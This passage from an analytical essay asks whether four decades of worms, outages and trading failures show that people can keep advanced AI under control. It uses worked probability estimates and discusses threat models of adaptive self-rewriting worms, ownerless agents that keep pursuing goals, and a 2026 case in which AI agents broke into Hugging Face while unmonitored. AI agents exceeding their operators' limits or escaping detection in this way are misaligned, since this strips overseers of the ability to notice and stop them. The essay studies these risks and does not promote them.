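The record supports the optimistic claim. Over nearly four decades, people connected most of the world's economy to computers, and no computer failure has cost the world more than a tiny share of its income. A 1988 prediction that worms would make the Internet unusable would have been wrong.

However, the worst failures have become larger. As a share of world output, NotPetya cost more than 200 times as much as the highest estimate for the Morris worm. When losses vary this much, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to how large future losses could be. NotPetya alone makes up more than 40% of the total in the table, so anyone in 2016 who judged from past losses would have badly underestimated the damage one worm could do.

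The harm also stayed small partly for reasons unrelated to human control of the programs. Morris and Slammer's author wrote no destructive payload, and Conficker's operators sold fake antivirus software though they could have erased millions of machines. Criminals and governments generally want the Internet to keep working because they use it too, and their restraint has probably protected people more than any patch. That protection lasts only while the makers of dangerous programs have reasons to hold back.

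Recovery usually came from outside the system that had failed. Maersk needed a server the attack had missed, and hospitals and Facebook needed people who could reach the machines in person. The incidents in the table are evidence that a society can repair part of its computing while the rest of society still works. They are much weaker evidence about a failure that also disables the people who make the repairs, and people worry about advanced AI mainly because it might cause such a failure.

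### What repeated failures of scope prove

A pessimist could conclude from the same history that control was never as good as people claimed. Programs repeatedly ended up in places their makers had not intended, from the worm at Xerox PARC to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

This is true of worms. Once code runs on strangers' machines, its author generally has only the controls he built in before releasing it, and those cannot correct a mistake he notices later.

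The argument fails against people who never claimed that control was perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents and argue that institutions learn from them. Each of the main cases led to a change: an emergency response team in 1988, price bands in 2013 and staged releases of CrowdStrike's files in 2024. Automatic updates have also made unpatched machines less common. In addition, a list of investigated failures cannot show what share of programs escape control.

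Each time, though, people fixed the failure they had just seen, and the next one came by a different route. The circuit breakers designed after the crash of 1987 were too slow for the flash crash of 2010, and CrowdStrike and Google released code changes in stages but not data changes. This pattern matters for AI. It is an acceptable way to learn if every failure leaves enough working for another attempt.

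Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to notice dangerous systems early, because companies will require an AI system to prove reliable in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a system that takes its orders too literally would fail those earlier tests. CrowdStrike and Rogers are direct counterexamples. Both became less cautious because earlier files or steps had worked, although those had not tested the part that failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were failures of practice, which regulators and insurers can correct, but both companies were experienced and had strong reasons to be careful.

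The history of computing supports Danzig's conclusion better than the sweeping one. He expected some accidents and some loss of control when people introduce complicated new technologies, and both have happened in computing. It does not follow that the losses will be permanent.

### Whether programs that cannot plan are any guide

Bostrom's reason for treating the flash crash as a digression applies to nearly every case in the record. A worm does not know that anybody is trying to stop it. If worms and faults lack the one trait that makes advanced AI frightening, their history is weak evidence for both optimists and pessimists about human control.

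The difference between worms and advanced AI is smaller than it looks in one way, because many worms did resist removal. Conficker blocked security updates, and some versions of Shai-Hulud erase files when somebody cancels a stolen token. But programmers had to plan this resistance beforehand, and it stayed the same after release. Defenders could study the worm until they found something its programmer had overlooked, such as the file names that blocked the Morris worm and NotPetya. People regained control largely because they could adapt to worms that had no ability to adapt in response.

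AI agents weaken this reply. The worm that Guan and colleagues built exploited newly published weaknesses and sometimes rewrote its own code, so defenders would have no fixed program to study. Such a worm spreads as Code Red did, which a chatbot does not, but it also changes its approach when something blocks it, as Bostrom's superintelligence would. The old evidence about how worms spread therefore becomes more relevant to AI, while the old evidence about stopping them becomes less relevant. This hurts the optimist's case because the record on stopping worms was the more reassuring part of the evidence.

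Nobody has seen an adaptive worm in the wild, however, and agents have weaknesses that worms lacked. A capable model needs powerful hardware, which defenders can isolate or owners can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers find them. AI defences might matter a great deal against fast worms, because Moore and colleagues found that only an automatic defence could react in time.

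#### What the Hugging Face attack adds

The July 2026 attack is the closest thing to a test, and commentators disagree about what it was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to it. The agents' message board was certainly an unplanned interaction, but tight coupling fits less well, because the attack lasted three days and operators could have intervened if they had been watching. The lack of monitoring looks more like the ordinary negligence that Andrew Hopkins blamed for most disasters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* supports this reading. The institute, which ran exercises in April and June 2025 on a loss of control at an AI company, found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

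Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, rejected the idea that the agents had been scheming. He said in Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that OpenAI had trained a model to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking and asked it to break into things, so of course it used the gaps it found. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), made a related complaint in an article that the university republished. She criticised accounts that gave the agents human qualities, including a podcaster's story of successive "AI civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves for one another.

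Shipper is probably right that the purpose came from people, an explanation that resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener. But a program that keeps trying routes until one works is hard to contain whether or not it wants to escape, because its operators have to close every gap. Control depends on whether people can find and stop it in time, and in July an outside company was the first to notice the attack.

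Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that the models had become capable enough for a mistake in a test to spill over into real systems. He expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point. The companies have disclosed only limited damage, but the case adds to the argument about planning because it is the first well-documented attack on an outside company in which the attacking programs chose their own methods and their makers learned of it afterwards.

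Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade a loss of control by its severity and persistence. Their scale runs from deviation through bounded loss to strict loss, which people cannot reverse. The Hugging Face attack would be near the bottom of that scale. So would almost every case in the history of computing, including the expensive ones, because people eventually repaired the damage. Conficker is harder to place because it persisted for more than ten years but did little harm for most of them.

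### Misuse or loss of control

Most malicious software does what the people behind it want. NotPetya destroyed data for the people who sent it, Emotet's operators sold other criminals access to infected computers, and Shai-Hulud steals passwords for its makers. One could therefore treat the whole history of malware as evidence about misuse rather than about whether machines escape human control.

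This is right for NotPetya, which caused the largest single loss in the record. NotPetya failed the test of scope, but its makers chose to release a destructive program that spread automatically, and they intended the damage it did in Ukraine. A similar attack that used AI would be a reason to fear people armed with AI, but little evidence that the AI itself might turn against them.

The objection does not cover outages or trading failures, which nobody intended and which make up about half of the cases in earlier sections. It also treats misuse and loss of control as separate categories, although some programs began as misuse and later escaped control. Conficker and PlugX kept running after their operators had lost or abandoned them. By the *International AI Safety Report*'s standard, these programs were outside anyone's control, even though people had started them on purpose.

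These orphaned worms did surprisingly little harm once no one was controlling them. Without orders, Conficker mostly copied itself and PlugX waited for commands. A program with a fixed payload does nothing new when its operators disappear, but an AI agent could keep pursuing its task, choose new means and perhaps earn money to pay for computing power. Losing control of agents could therefore matter more than losing control of worms did, so the limited harm from these worms offers little reassurance.

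Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the line between misuse and misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's or user's intent) matters less for defence than people think. They want to put the main protection in the systems an AI might attack, by securing critical infrastructure and improving cybersecurity, because this would work regardless of who or what directs the attack. They are right about patches, which protect a server equally well against a worm that a criminal controls and one that nobody controls.

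Several of the most effective measures in the record worked only because people were behind the program. Police arrested members of the Conficker ring and seized Emotet's servers. If a self-replicating program has no operator, there is no one to arrest, and it may not need a command server. Patching has also worked poorly when it depended on owners to install the fixes, as with Slammer and Conficker.

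### What a clean record can rule out

No worm, outage or trading failure has yet caused an irreversible loss of human control over computing. We can roughly calculate how reassuring that is. Suppose people agree on 100 comparable cases in which a program got out of hand, and that humans regained control every time.

If each case had carried a 3% chance of an irreversible loss, the chance of getting through all 100 without one would have been 0.97^100, or about 5%. A higher risk would have made the clean record even less likely, so 100 cases without an irreversible loss give a 95% upper bound of about 3% per case. The record therefore does not rule out a 3% risk per case, which would mean about a 95% chance of at least one irreversible loss in the next 100 cases.

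The 3% is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record. The best guess is lower, and a risk of zero fits the record perfectly. A method that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to choose a middle value assumes that every risk between 0% and 100% was equally likely before anyone looked. After 100 clean cases, it gives a risk of about 1% for the next case and about a 50% chance of at least one irreversible loss in the next 100. Few people would start from that assumption about worms, since hardly anybody ever thought a worm was as likely as not to end human control. Someone who starts out more confident that people will keep control gets lower figures, but most of that confidence comes from something other than the 100 cases.

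A longer record lowers the upper bound on the risk only slowly. It would take about 5,840 cases without an irreversible loss to bring the bound low enough that the chance of one in the next 100 cases is at most 5%.

These calculations also wrongly assume that every case carries the same risk and that the cases are independent. Defenders learn from one worm how to stop the next, which lowers the risk, but each decade connects more of the economy to the same few services, which raises the damage a single fault can do. The bound applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones, so if the next 100 cases involve AI agents that plan, the 3% bound would not be reliable for them.

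### How far the record should change a person's mind

How strongly the record should move someone who is unsure whether advanced AI will be controllable depends on how much more likely the record would be if advanced AI were controllable by default than if it were not.

Suppose that controllable AI would make a history like the real one 90% likely, and that uncontrollable AI would still make it 80% likely. The second number is high because worms and routers are simple, so people would probably have recovered from their failures even in a world where advanced AI is going to be uncontrollable. Somebody who starts at 50% then calculates

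0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The whole history of computing raises this person's belief that AI is controllable by three percentage points. The same evidence would raise a 20% belief to 22% and an 80% belief to 82%. To raise a 50% belief to 90%, the record would have to be nine times as likely if AI is controllable as if it is not.

The two likelihoods are illustrative, and an optimist may think the second is too high. If controlling technology is a general skill, a world with uncontrollable AI would probably already have had reactors or networks that people failed to control. If that likelihood is 30% instead of 80%, the same calculation gives 75%. The disagreement is about whether control of worms and control of advanced AI have a common cause. More examples of worms cannot settle it, because both sides expect worms to be controllable.

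The failures of scope can be added to the calculation as separate evidence. If the probability that programs would have escaped their limits this often is 70% if AI is controllable and 80% if it is not, the odds of control fall by an eighth, and 53% drops back to just under 50%. The recoveries and the failures then almost exactly cancel out. Anyone who thinks that together they point strongly in either direction has to explain why the history of computing would have been different if the other view of AI were true.

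### The choice of reference class

Both calculations depend on which past cases people count. If they include every program ever run, the upper bound on risk becomes tiny, but payroll programs would have stayed under control whether or not advanced AI will. The likelihoods in the second calculation then become almost equal, so even this enormous record barely changes the estimate of risk.

Alternatively, they could count only AI agents that went beyond their operators' limits. These resemble advanced AI much more closely, but there are very few of them. With ten clean cases, the 95% upper bound is about 26% per case. The 40-year record of computing contains fewer cases the more closely they resemble what people worry about, so it can't provide a sample that is both large and closely comparable.

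Narayanan and Kapoor go further and write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, which is one reason they distrust numerical forecasts of disaster. Yet they also assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns, such as slow adoption, to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. That assumption uses past technologies as a reference class. They could answer that past technologies can help predict how quickly firms will adopt a tool but can't reasonably be used to put a probability on extinction. That answer is consistent, but it limits the historical argument for control as much as the one for disaster, because a record that can't be used to estimate the risk of catastrophe also can't show that the risk is low.

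The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), criticized the same point on different grounds. In her reading, Narayanan and Kapoor go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually, to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, to concluding that it is normal. A technology could spread slowly and still be of a new kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that control will not be enough unless the AI's own aims are also safe, and that it is a mistake to label a risk speculative and then give it less attention.

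In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to an argument that AI's unexpected new abilities make it fundamentally different from earlier technologies and justify extraordinary government powers. They stressed the drawbacks of such powers and proposed ways to make society more resilient without them. The record of outages supports building resilience whether or not AI is fundamentally different, because backups, separate recovery access and staged releases limited the damage in cases with very different causes.

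### Histories that nobody survives to record

Another reason to be careful with a clean record is that if a failure of control had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. People can therefore only look back on a history without such a failure, however great the risk was.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper. If 1,000 imaginary histories each pass through 100 dangerous cases, about 48 survive when each case has a 3% chance of killing everyone, and about 905 survive when the chance is 0.1%. The survivors in both groups see the same unbroken record. On the shadow view, they should learn nothing about the risk from it, because any survivor would see that record under either risk. In the calculation with 90% and 80%, both numbers become 100%, so a 50% belief stays at 50%.

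The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that people who find themselves alive have good evidence that the risk was low, even though they could not have observed the alternative. Survival is about 19 times as likely if the risk is 0.1% as if it is 3%. Similarly, in a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen has excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have noticed being dead.

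The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters less for worms and outages than for nuclear weapons. None of the programs in the record could plausibly have killed everyone, so very few incidents would be missing for lack of survivors. A lesser irreversible loss, such as a network that nobody could ever make safe again, would have left plenty of people to describe it, and nobody has described one. That absence is therefore evidence about losses of that kind. The selection effect would be much stronger for machines powerful enough to kill all their observers, and Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent AI would be that powerful.

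Near misses offer a partial way around the problem, because people survive to report them, and Scott Sagan relied on them in his study of nuclear weapons. For AI agents, the count of near misses depends largely on companies that have few duties to report them. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack, or let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study it for six days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that similar incidents could go unreported even in Europe. It mentions two that came to light only later, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and one in June involving an Australian government health portal.
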